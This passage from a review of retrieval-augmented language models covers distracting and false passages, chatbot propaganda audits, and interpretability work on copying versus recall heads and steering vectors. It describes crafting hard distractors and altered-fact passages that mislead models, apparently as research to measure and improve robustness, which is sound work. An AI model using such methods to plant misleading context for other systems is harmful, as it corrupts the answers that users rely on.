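A score near 0 means the model treats the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers anyway. The score takes little compute because computing this probability requires no text generation. However, a model may fail to follow the instruction and answer from stored knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, where this tendency should affect all of them similarly.

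To check whether the score predicts real harm, they placed a second passage, the distractor, beside the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. They called distractors scoring below 0.2 weak and those above 0.8 hard. For four of the seven models, the table gives the accuracy with the gold passage alone and the percentage points lost after adding the distractor.

| Model | Accuracy with gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
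|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Even with the correct answer in the prompt, hard distractors lowered the scores of all seven models, by 5.9 points for the largest model and by up to 11.5 points for the others.

In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a hard distractor for the experiment. It describes the song's first appearance in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, still gave that film as the answer. The distractor scored 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B answered correctly when given a weak distractor about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

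The small model picked out a phrase of the right type near the right words, as did the 2022 reader that kept answering "1995" after every sentence supporting it had been negated. This behavior may also explain why near misses do more harm than random passages. A passage about the right song may contain several film titles for the reader to pick from, while a passage about the Cayman Islands contains none.

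Better search makes the remaining irrelevant passages more distracting. Among passages without the answer, those that the retriever ranked higher were more distracting on average. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the top results, made the passages in the top positions more distracting still. This is likely because a useless passage reaches the top only if it closely resembles a useful one, and that resemblance also misleads the language model. Search with the reranker supplied the most distracting passage for 52% of questions, counting ties. For the rest, the most distracting passage came from another method, such as having Claude write a passage that hedged or denied a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on the most distracting passages improved accuracy, mainly on questions where no passage contained the answer.

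### Can random documents help?

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that passages related to the question but lacking the answer lowered accuracy, while adding random documents to the retrieved ones in a prompt could raise it. Later work has supported the first finding more clearly than the second. Amiraz and colleagues, whose team includes Cuconasu, describe the earlier result more modestly, saying it showed that random passages do not degrade answers. But *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* also found that some kinds of noise can help.

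But in tests by Yoran and colleagues, Llama-2-13B was less accurate with only a random passage than with no passage. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model given a random passage next to a good one can still use the good one. In experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, even weak distractors beside a gold passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, though most weak distractors are probably closer to the topic than random passages are.

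ClashEval suggests one way extra text might sometimes help. When Wu and colleagues added four more passages, chosen for their similarity to the question, GPT-4o gave up correct answers for the false value 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%. Its accuracy with a correct passage fell only slightly, from 94.1% to 92.2%. Claude Opus improved less at resisting false values, and its accuracy with a correct passage fell further, from 93.9% to 84.3%. Extra text seems to make models rely less on any single passage, whether it is true or false, without helping them tell which it is.

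### Features that should not matter

A reader's answer can also change even when the content of a passage stays the same. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote Wikipedia passages in simpler or more academic language, had language models paraphrase them, and reordered their sentences. They also converted passages to formats such as HTML, JSON, Markdown and YAML, and attached dates or web links. They kept only the versions that another model judged equivalent in meaning and that still contained the answer. In one case, a passage gave the atomic number of indium as 49. The reader answered 49 when the passage was in JSON and 59 when it was in Markdown or YAML.

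The main measure is the share of questions on which the answer stays right or stays wrong after the passages are changed. When Mistral-7B was given passages containing the answer to questions it could already answer without them, simpler wording left 85.0% of results unchanged. It turned 7.3% from right to wrong and 7.7% from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely changed and would not have shown this instability. HTML was more harmful, turning 9.3% from right to wrong and only 3.7% from wrong to right. Adding a date changed about 5% of results.

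Stored knowledge gave little protection, since results were about as unstable on questions that Mistral-7B could answer without retrieved text as on those it could not. Larger models were more stable, though not perfectly so, on a small set of cases chosen because both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had failed on them. GPT-4o's results stayed the same in 89% of these cases when the passage contained a Twitter link. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, was less stable than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the correct answer for both versions of a passage, its stability under changes of style rose from 87.5% to 94.5% on a separate set of web pages.

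Labels can also affect how much a model trusts a passage. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, labelled each passage as written by a human or by a language model and asked GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral to cite their sources. The models were more likely to cite passages labelled as human, even when the label was false. With the same passages, 57.2% of Llama 3's citations were correct when only the useful passage was labelled as human, and 45.4% when the labels were reversed. Its answer accuracy hardly changed (74.8% and 73.0%).

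Most of these tests use passages that contain the right answer, so they measure instability rather than over-trust. But they show that how much a reader relies on a passage depends partly on features unrelated to whether it is true.

### Chatbots and search summaries in 2026

Wu and colleagues note that in 2024 Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned inaccurate or satirical pages. Auditors test deployed products for this kind of failure by asking them about false stories already circulating.

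NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an audit that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. An example of the second kind is "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery that Russia had shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

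The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and most of their other answers mixed it with useful cautions. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the relevant links on the search engines' first page offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%).

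The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. They debunked the stories more than half the time, but they failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, Bing's mostly failed and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported less favourable results in August 2026. Several models repeated misinformation when Full Fact asked them about fake images and false claims, both before and after it published corrections. The later errors are more telling because a reliable page was available by then.

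A year earlier, NewsGuard's own audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024, according to The Decoder. Over that year, chatbots gained live web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose much less, from about 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard also found the chatbots had become more prone to spreading falsehoods during breaking news. The 2026 audit used different questions and scoring, so the two audits do not establish a trend.

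Such audits show what users see, but they can't isolate over-trust because the testers did not also have the chatbots answer without searching. Many of the stories were also so recent that a model may have known nothing about them. The products differ in search index, instructions and model, so any of these could explain Bing's poor result. The leading questions are another possible cause, since a model may accept a false premise from the user rather than from a page.

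NPR found that sources aligned with the states behind the stories appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. Over-trust in the retrieved pages could explain this, but so could bad sources dominating the results on the hardest questions. A cleaner test would save the pages each product retrieved, give the same pages to every model, and then repeat the questions with no pages.

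### When following the passage is right

Developers add retrieval largely to supply facts a model lacks, and for those facts the model should follow the passage. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of questions correctly without a passage and 94.1% with a correct one. On recent news, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%. Even the altered passages of Chen, Qian and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, from 44.7% with no passage to 63.0%.

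A rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows how bad passages must be before a reader should ignore them all. Suppose that a reader always follows its passage and that a false passage always leads to a wrong answer. If a share *w* of the passages is false, the reader's accuracy is (1 − *w*) times its accuracy with a correct passage. This equals its closed-book accuracy when

$$w = 1 - \frac{\text{closed-book accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with a correct passage}}$$

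For GPT-4o on all of ClashEval, the result is 1 − 0.467/0.941, or about 50%. Following every passage is therefore more accurate than ignoring them all as long as fewer than about half are false. The threshold is 91% for news and 33% for drug doses. It is lower for doses because GPT-4o already knew more of them and made more mistakes in reading them. The calculation treats all errors as equal, although a wrong dose can do far more damage than a wrong name.

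No single level of trust in retrieved text suits both a curated medical reference and the open web. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes this objection to readers that use a fixed rule to favour either the context or the model's own answer. On a benchmark that changes only the supplied context, each method it tested did well with right contexts or with wrong ones, but not both. Measuring how much the context changes the model's prediction is not enough to decide which source to believe. The change is larger when the context is wrong, but it is equally large whether the model's own answer is right or wrong. The paper's proposed reader therefore also takes a setting for how likely the context is to be right, and shifts the odds between the two sources accordingly.

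## How copying and recall compete inside the network

When a passage contradicts a fact that a model has memorized, different parts of the network can support different answers, and the model outputs the answer with the higher score. Researchers have located some of these parts and can often make a model copy from the passage or ignore it by strengthening or weakening them. Most of the models studied are small, and the passage is often a single sentence, but the experiments help explain why near misses and false passages lead to wrong answers.

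### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a vector and updates these vectors through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head gives every available token a weight, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current token's vector. The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately and seems to store much of what the model has memorized. Layer ℓ changes a token's vector *x* as follows, where *a* is the combined output of the heads and *m* is the output of the feed-forward layer:

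$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because each layer only adds to the vector, researchers can estimate how much a single head raises or lowers the score of a particular token.

Copying depends on attention, since a feed-forward layer has no access to other tokens. Recall uses both attention and feed-forward layers. When a prompt asks for the capital of Poland, early feed-forward layers add related facts to the vector for "Poland", and later attention heads carry "Warsaw" from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. If the prompt also contains a claim that the capital is London, other heads carry "London" to the same position.

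### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Few attention heads copy text from the context. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence, such as one recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head gave the most weight to the same token in the hidden sentence. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the hidden sentence's tokens.

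When the researchers turned off the 50 strongest copying heads, every model's score on the task fell below 50%. Turning off random heads did much less damage. A model without its copying heads still wrote fluently, but it gave the wrong answer, recommending going to the beach. When models answered from stored knowledge without writing out their reasoning, their answers hardly changed, so recall can work without the heads that copying needs.

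Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested copying against recall with prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They used 200 of these to measure how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B raised the score of the memorized city relative to the stated one.

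One head in layer 15 consistently favored the memorized city. When Yu and colleagues multiplied its output by −0.7, reversing its contribution, the share of answers giving the false city rose from 26% to 86%, and the share giving the memorized one fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memorized answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough to restore recall because the feed-forward layers also store facts.

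This head does not control trust in general. The words it promotes most strongly are geographical, and the same change failed on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements on many subjects. There, the change made both the stated and the memorized answers less common and other answers more common.

Groups of heads generalize better to other subjects. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found "memory heads" in the middle and later layers that fetch the memorized answer, and "context heads" that fetch the answer in the prompt. To trace the flow of information, they blocked attention from the final token to particular words. When GPT-2 XL was about to answer from memory, blocking attention to the false capital in the prompt's false statement made the true capital more likely. Blocking attention to the country's name in that statement made the true capital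 less likely, so the model was using the name to recall the answer.

Jin and colleagues then switched off the heads that worked against whichever source they wanted the model to use. The average results for eight models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on the capitals questions were:

| Source to strengthen | Share of answers from that source, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 49.7% | 93.7% |
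| The prompt | 50.3% | 88.8% |

Unlike with a single head, restoring recall here was no harder than inducing copying. The researchers chose the heads using only capitals, but the change also worked to a lesser extent on other subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorized answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals and from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a true statement followed by a false one. It chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the true statement instead of recalling it, so an answer that agrees with stored knowledge can still be copied. Stored knowledge may have helped select which statement to copy, although the order of the statements may also have mattered. Something similar may have happened when Chen and colleagues swapped the answer in only half of their passages and the reader favored the original.

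### Heads that suppress copying

A true answer can also win because the false one loses support. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with a redefined fact, such as a claim that Google developed the iPhone, and then had it complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false word 96% of the time. Two attention heads strongly counteracted this by attending to the false word and lowering its score, but they did little to raise the true word's score directly.

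When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. They describe this as strengthening factual recall. If they are right, these models already contain parts that resist false statements, which would be encouraging for anyone trying to reduce over-trust.

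*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenged that interpretation by putting true statements in the prompts instead of false ones. If the heads opposed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have done little harm. But when the researchers strengthened them tenfold, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, even though it was in the prompt. Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads seem to suppress copying whether the statement is true or false.

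Some of the apparent recall may also have been copying from another part of the prompt. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. The evidence of recall was better for Pythia-6.9B, whose share of true answers rose from about 30% to about 40% on prompts where the name didn't contain the answer.

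Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's role can depend on the subject. One head in Pythia-6.9B favored the false answer for questions about locations and the true answer for questions about languages. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search over the whole dataset could easily have missed it.

If a model suppressed all copying, it would reject more false passages but also more gold ones, so a useful change would have to depend on the passage. Even within one model, the balance between copying and recall shifts with the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally relied more on memory, as in the original study, but rewording the question could change the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. They also cite a 2025 study in which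 memory and context heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Labels such as "memory head" are therefore safest as descriptions of what a head does on one type of prompt.

### Relevance first, then copying

Most of these models were not trained with a retriever. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, which was. ATLAS and the retriever that supplied its passages were trained together to answer questions, and the version they studied had further training on Natural Questions. The table shows its answers to "What is the capital of Sweden?" when given each of six passages.

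| Claim in the passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634" | Milan | 0.98 |
| The same sentence without "in Sweden" | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Milan has been "the capital" since 1634, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.51 |
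| Milan became Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

The third passage doesn't mention capitals, yet it produced the wrong answer with even higher probability than the false claim above it. When the words "in Sweden" were removed, ATLAS answered "Stockholm" again, so naming a city and the right country was enough to make it copy the city.

To see how this happens inside the network, Farahani and Johansson used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one intermediate step. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a passage, so either source could have supplied the answer. They then replaced the answer in the passage with a false one of the same type and measured the model's preference for the false answer:

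$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{passage})}$$

*Y* is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the false one is more likely. The total effect of the swap is the increase in *Y* between the original passage and the swapped one. The following steps show which parts of the network carry that effect:

1. Run ATLAS on the swapped passage and save its internal states, such as the vector for each token at each layer.
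2. Run it on the original passage, but replace one of its states with the saved version.
3. Measure how far *Y* moves towards the false answer.

The last step gives the indirect effect of that state:

$$\text{IE} = Y(\text{original passage, one state from the swapped run}) - Y(\text{original passage})$$

If replacing the state for "Stockholm" with the saved state for "Milan" makes the model much more likely to answer "Milan", then that state helps carry the copied word to the output. Repeating this replacement across tokens and layers shows where copying takes place.

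Almost all of the effect came from the answer word. The states for the subject ("Sweden") and the relation ("capital") had effects close to zero. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered more than attention. ATLAS reads the passage with one network and writes the answer with another. Farahani and Johansson think the feed-forward layers convert the answer word into a form the second network can use.

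A second experiment examined what triggers the copying. The passage always contained the false answer, and the researchers added random noise to the vectors for either the subject or the relation words. They then restored one clean state at a time and measured how far the model moved back towards the false answer. Restoring the subject and relation words had the largest effects in early layers, but the effect shifted to the answer word in later layers. Overall, the subject and relation words mattered about equally, even though the subject seems more important in the Sweden example.

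Farahani and Johansson interpret these results as evidence of two stages. The model first uses the subject and relation words to assess whether the passage is relevant, and if it is, copies the answer word. They found similar patterns with real passages from ATLAS's retriever, although they repeated only the test on subject words for the first stage.

The two stages fit the fact that some bad passages do more harm than others. A random passage usually lacks the subject and relation words, so it should fail the relevance stage. A near miss contains some of them, which was enough for the sentence about Milan being well known in Sweden to pass. A well-made false passage contains all of them and should pass as easily as a gold one.

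ATLAS may be better than other readers at rejecting irrelevant text. As Farahani and Johansson note, it was trained with passages of varying quality and had to learn to fall back on stored knowledge when the passages were poor. An ordinary language model that receives passages only in its prompt may not assess relevance the same way.

### Steering a model towards copying or recall

In a later study, *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to control the choice between copying and recall directly in three such ordinary models. They wrote pairs of sentences, one relevant to a question and one irrelevant, that contained the same false answer. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica. For a question about which continent it is on, the relevant sentence placed it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one described the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds.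 The set had 7,642 examples covering 27 relations, such as place of death and continent.

The researchers recorded each model's internal vectors while it read the two kinds of sentence. For each layer ℓ and type of position *k*, such as the false answer word or the last token of the prompt, they subtracted one average from the other:

$$v_{\ell,k} = \mu_{\ell,k}^{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\ell,k}^{\text{relevant}}$$

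The result is a steering vector. Adding it to a token's vector *h* should make the passage seem less relevant to the model, and subtracting it should make the passage seem more relevant:

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \alpha \, v_{\ell,k}$$

The number α sets the direction and strength of the push. Farahani and colleagues tested pushes toward recall on confident false claims, which the models normally copied. They tested pushes toward copying on vague sentences that the models normally ignored, such as one stating that official logs include an entry for the false answer.

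A strength of −3 worked best for inducing copying, while restoring recall took +30. At ±100 the models' output broke down. The table gives the highest success rates when the question came before the passage. PopQA and EntityQuestions are sets of questions about people, places and works.

| Model | Recall restored, PopQA | Recall restored, EntityQuestions | Copying induced, PopQA | Copying induced, EntityQuestions |
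|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

These figures come from a caption in the paper. Some differ in the main text, which gives 42% rather than 53% for Gemma's restored recall on EntityQuestions and 54% rather than 46% for T5Gemma's induced copying on PopQA.

In every row of the table, recall returned more often than copying appeared, although the paper's subtitle describes copying as easier to induce. The gap was wider when the passage came before the question, as in many retrieval systems, with recall returning in 43% to 70% of cases and copying appearing in only 3% to 31%. "Easier" refers to other measures. Inducing copying took a smaller push and did less damage to the fluency of the output. The researchers could also induce copying by changing the answer word, the subject or the last token,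 whereas recall returned only when they changed the answer word, although some captions in the appendix contradict this.

Even the tenfold difference in strength is hard to interpret. The researchers computed a separate vector for each layer, and the two pushes worked best at different layers. In Gemma, a push at layer 6 restored recall most often, while a push at layer 12 restored copying most often. A strength of 30 at one layer is therefore not in the same units as a strength of 3 at another. The starting points also differed. In one test, the push had to overcome a direct false claim, and in the other, it had to make a model copy a word from a sentence that did not answer the question.

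Disrupting copying restored recall in the Gemma experiment. Changing the vector for the false answer reduced later attention to that word and increased attention to the subject of the question. The probabilities then shifted from the false answer to the true one. Weakening the false word had a similar effect in GPT-2.

These results may not generalize. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the steering was much less effective in the smallest. The passages were short sentences built from templates. Each model was also instructed to copy the exact answer from the passage if it was there, and to use its own knowledge only if the answer was absent or unclear. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have shaped the choice being measured.

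Steering also can't show how a model chooses when nobody interferes, because it may change the answer without acting on whatever normally determines it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) makes this point about earlier steering work. It instead swaps internal values between prompts that present the same kind of claim with high or low authority, so the changes use only values the model produces on its own.

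### What training changes

The experiments with swapped answers suggest that readers learn from their training examples how far to trust passages. Training could build new machinery for copying or adjust machinery that already exists. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared nine ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B, an instruction-tuned model, and examined its internals before and after training. Their results favor the view that training adjusts existing machinery.

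They first identified the eight heads, out of 336, that mattered most when the prompt contradicted a memorized fact. At least seven of these remained in the top eight in each of the six trained versions they examined. None of the original eight were in the top eight for a matched task that needed only recall. Wu, Wang and colleagues likewise found that models kept largely the same copying heads after fine-tuning, and that these heads were already present before instruction tuning.

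Gupta and Gupta also computed a steering direction from the original model, before any of the nine kinds of training. The strongest training method used pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the one that matched the passage. On test questions like those in training, the share of conflicts in which the model followed the passage rose from 58.6% to 96.4%.

The researchers then subtracted the original steering direction from the trained model. The model followed the passage 42.5% of the time on CounterFact, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. Part of this drop came from an increase in answers that matched neither source. Adding the direction to the original model, at a strength that passed their checks for side effects, reproduced 35% of the gain from training. So the preference training seems to work largely by strengthening a tendency the model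 already had.

This competition could explain why a model's trust in retrieved text can change so quickly, since shifting the balance between copying and recall is easier than learning to copy from nothing. The preference training reached about 90% of its final effect after 160 of 800 steps, and Kim and colleagues changed how much their models relied on context with only 500 steps of extra training.

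Reinforcement learning had little effect in the same study. The model may have given the passage's answer too rarely for a reward to reinforce it, as in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the same reinforcement learning added only 0.1 percentage points even after supervised training made that answer more common. It may have mattered more that most of the reward schemes did not directly reward following the passage over memory.

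This research does not yet connect the reliability of training passages to the strength of particular heads. Testing this would require training copies of one reader on passages with different rates of accuracy and measuring the same heads in each. The learned-trust account also does not explain why a mention of Sweden affects ATLAS's answer so strongly. Perhaps training passages that contained the subject and a word of the right type usually contained the answer too, so training did little to teach the model a stricter test.

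Gupta and Gupta studied training that makes a model follow passages more closely, whereas noise injection is meant to make it ignore bad passages. Ignoring them may require more than weakening the copying heads, because the model still has to copy from good passages.

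## Replacing passages at random: the RetRobust experiment

To learn to copy from good passages and ignore bad ones, a model needs training examples of both. In 2023, Yoran and colleagues created these examples by pairing many training questions with a worse passage than the best search result. Their method, RetRobust, requires little more than questions, correct answers and a search engine. They also trained the same model without the worse passages, which makes the effect of the noise easy to isolate.

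### The recipe

For questions that need only one search, the method has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, leaving out any that a version of GPT-3 answers wrongly.
2. Search Google for each question, adding Wikipedia's address to the query to steer the results there.
3. Pick one of three passages with equal probability: the top result, the lowest result returned (about ninth on average), or the top result for a different question.
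4. Put that passage before the question and train Llama-2-13B to give the correct answer, whichever passage it received.

The training itself is ordinary maximum-likelihood fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make the target answer more probable. For a question *q*, a correct answer *a* and the chosen passage *r*, it reduces the loss

$$L = -\log p_\theta(a \mid r, q)$$

The model gets no label identifying which of the three passages it has received. Each training run took less than four hours on a single GPU.

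The GPT-3 check is meant to avoid training the model to make things up. If the passage is random and the model never learned the answer, training on the example rewards a confident guess. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and can probably answer many questions that Llama-2-13B cannot, so some examples may still train the smaller model to state facts it hasn't learned.

Other questions need several searches. To say where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, a model must first find out who he was. Yoran and colleagues had the model write follow-up questions and answer them one at a time, with a new search for each. Training a model to do this requires examples with correct intermediate steps, so they had GPT-3 write examples without retrieval and then filtered them.

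2WikiMQA lists the intermediate answers to its questions, so the researchers kept only chains that contained those answers. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger can deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, and they used only the final answer to check its chains. Because GPT-3 could reach that answer by bad reasoning, they generated five chains per question and kept one only if all five reached the correct answer. When they checked 50 chains from each dataset by hand, about 90% were correct for StrategyQA and more than 95% for 2WikiMQA. Each step in a chain became a separate training example with its own random choice of passage, so about 500 questions yielded more than 1,500 examples per dataset.

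### Why this discourages blind copying

Sample prompts in the paper illustrate the three pairings. One question asks where the Cayman Islands are on the map, and the answer is "western Caribbean Sea". The top search result contains that phrase, so copying gives the right answer. The low-ranked result describes a Wikipedia template for labeling a map of the islands but doesn't give their location. A random passage might be the top result for another question in the prompts, such as an encyclopedia entry on the Korean War. A model that copied a place name from that entry would answer "Korea". The target is "western Caribbean Sea" in all three cases, so with the second and third passages the model can lower its loss only by using stored knowledge.

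The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose that a reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when it copies from a good passage, 0.4 when it relies on stored knowledge and 0.01 when it copies from a bad passage. Its loss is then:

| Reader | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from every passage | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 3.11 |
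| Ignores every passage | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Copies only from relevant passages | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

With the mixture, the selective reader has the lowest loss. If every training passage were a top result that contained the answer, only the first column would apply. The reader that copies from everything would then do as well as the selective one, and training would not favor either.

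In real search results, a passage's rank doesn't reliably show whether it contains the answer. Two of the six low-ranked passages in the sample prompts contain it, and some top results lack it. The model never sees a passage's rank, so it has to judge from the text whether the passage is relevant to the question.

Random passages are visibly off topic, so a model trained with them can learn to trust off-topic passages less than on-topic ones. The altered facts in Kim and colleagues' training text had no visible sign of being wrong, so a model trained on that text could only learn to trust all context less. Random replacement should offer little protection against false passages, which also lack such a sign, but Yoran and colleagues did not test this.

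*Contrast Matters* (2026) supports this explanation with a related kind of training, in which the context contains solved examples of a task instead of retrieved passages. It covers four open models on tasks such as translation and writing database queries. Models that always trained with random examples gained little when the context contained related ones. Models that always trained with similar examples copied more and did worse when no close match was available. Varying the examples' similarity within each context and across batches made the models robust in both situations.

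### What the training achieved

The prompt for the untrained Llama-2-13B included a few worked examples, some with top results and some with low-ranked ones. With random passages, the model scored more than 10 points lower on average than with no passage. The table compares it with three trained versions by exact match on Natural Questions.

| Passage at test time | Prompted only | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
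|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 34.1% | – | – |
| Top result | 40.6% | 42.8% | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| Low-ranked result | 31.0% | 37.0% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Random | 22.0% | 31.1% | 31.4% | 33.8% |

With random passages, the model trained on the mixture scored 33.8%, nearly 12 points more than the prompted model. Training on the task helps even without passages, as the first row shows, so a fairer comparison is with the model that both trained and answered without them, which scored 34.1%. The two models' scores were within one standard deviation of each other on all three datasets, so on average a random passage did almost no harm. The model trained on the mixture still benefited from partly useful passages. With low-ranked results, it beat the model without passages by 3.8 points on Natural Questions and 2.8 on 2WikiMQA, though it was 1.2 points behind on StrategyQA.

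Each score covers only 500 questions, so a score near 34% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone. The paper's standard deviations leave this error out because they reflect only differences between three training runs. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because every model was tested on the same questions.

Equal averages can also hide changes in individual answers, as happened when Yang and colleagues simplified the wording of passages. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports the same effect for irrelevant text, including strings of random characters. The questions affected by different kinds of irrelevant text partly overlapped, with mean correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and 0.24 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Yoran and colleagues compared only averages, so random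 passages may have caused the trained model to lose some correct answers and gain others.

Yoran and colleagues also compared the trained model with Llama-2-70B, which is more than five times larger. On Natural Questions, with the top retrieved passages, the trained 13B model scored 45.7% and the best prompted 70B version scored 42.4%, even though the larger model led by 4.3 points without passages. They conclude that size alone is not enough for a model to use retrieved text well. But the 13B model trained without any passages scored 42.8%, also above the 70B model. Most of the advantage could therefore come from practice on the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of noise.

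Worked examples in a prompt did not have the same effect as training. On Natural Questions with random passages, the prompted model scored 28.2% when its examples contained no passages, 22.0% when they contained both top and low-ranked results, and 17.2% when they contained only top results. Even a few examples with top results seem to have made the model rely more on irrelevant passages, and mixing in low-ranked results only partly reversed this.

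### The gain lies in the worst case

To measure the effect of the noise, Yoran and colleagues compared training on the mixture with training on top results alone, keeping the questions, answers and training method the same. The table shows how many points the mixture added.

| Passage at test time | Natural Questions | 2WikiMQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | −0.6 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
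| Low-ranked result | −0.3 | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Random | +2.4 | +4.1 | +3.0 | +3.2 |

Nearly all of the benefit appears with random passages, which a working search engine should seldom return. The small differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. If one search in ten returned an unrelated passage and the rest returned normal top results, the average gain would be only about half a point (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.2). But the training did little or no harm when the passages were good.

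Training on top results may have been enough in most cases because they already contain some noise. When the top result lacks the answer, the training example rewards the model for using its stored knowledge, just as a deliberately bad passage would. Gold passages lack this noise, so random replacement might help more when training on them. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) reran the recipe and found that the choice of training passages mattered less for newer models.

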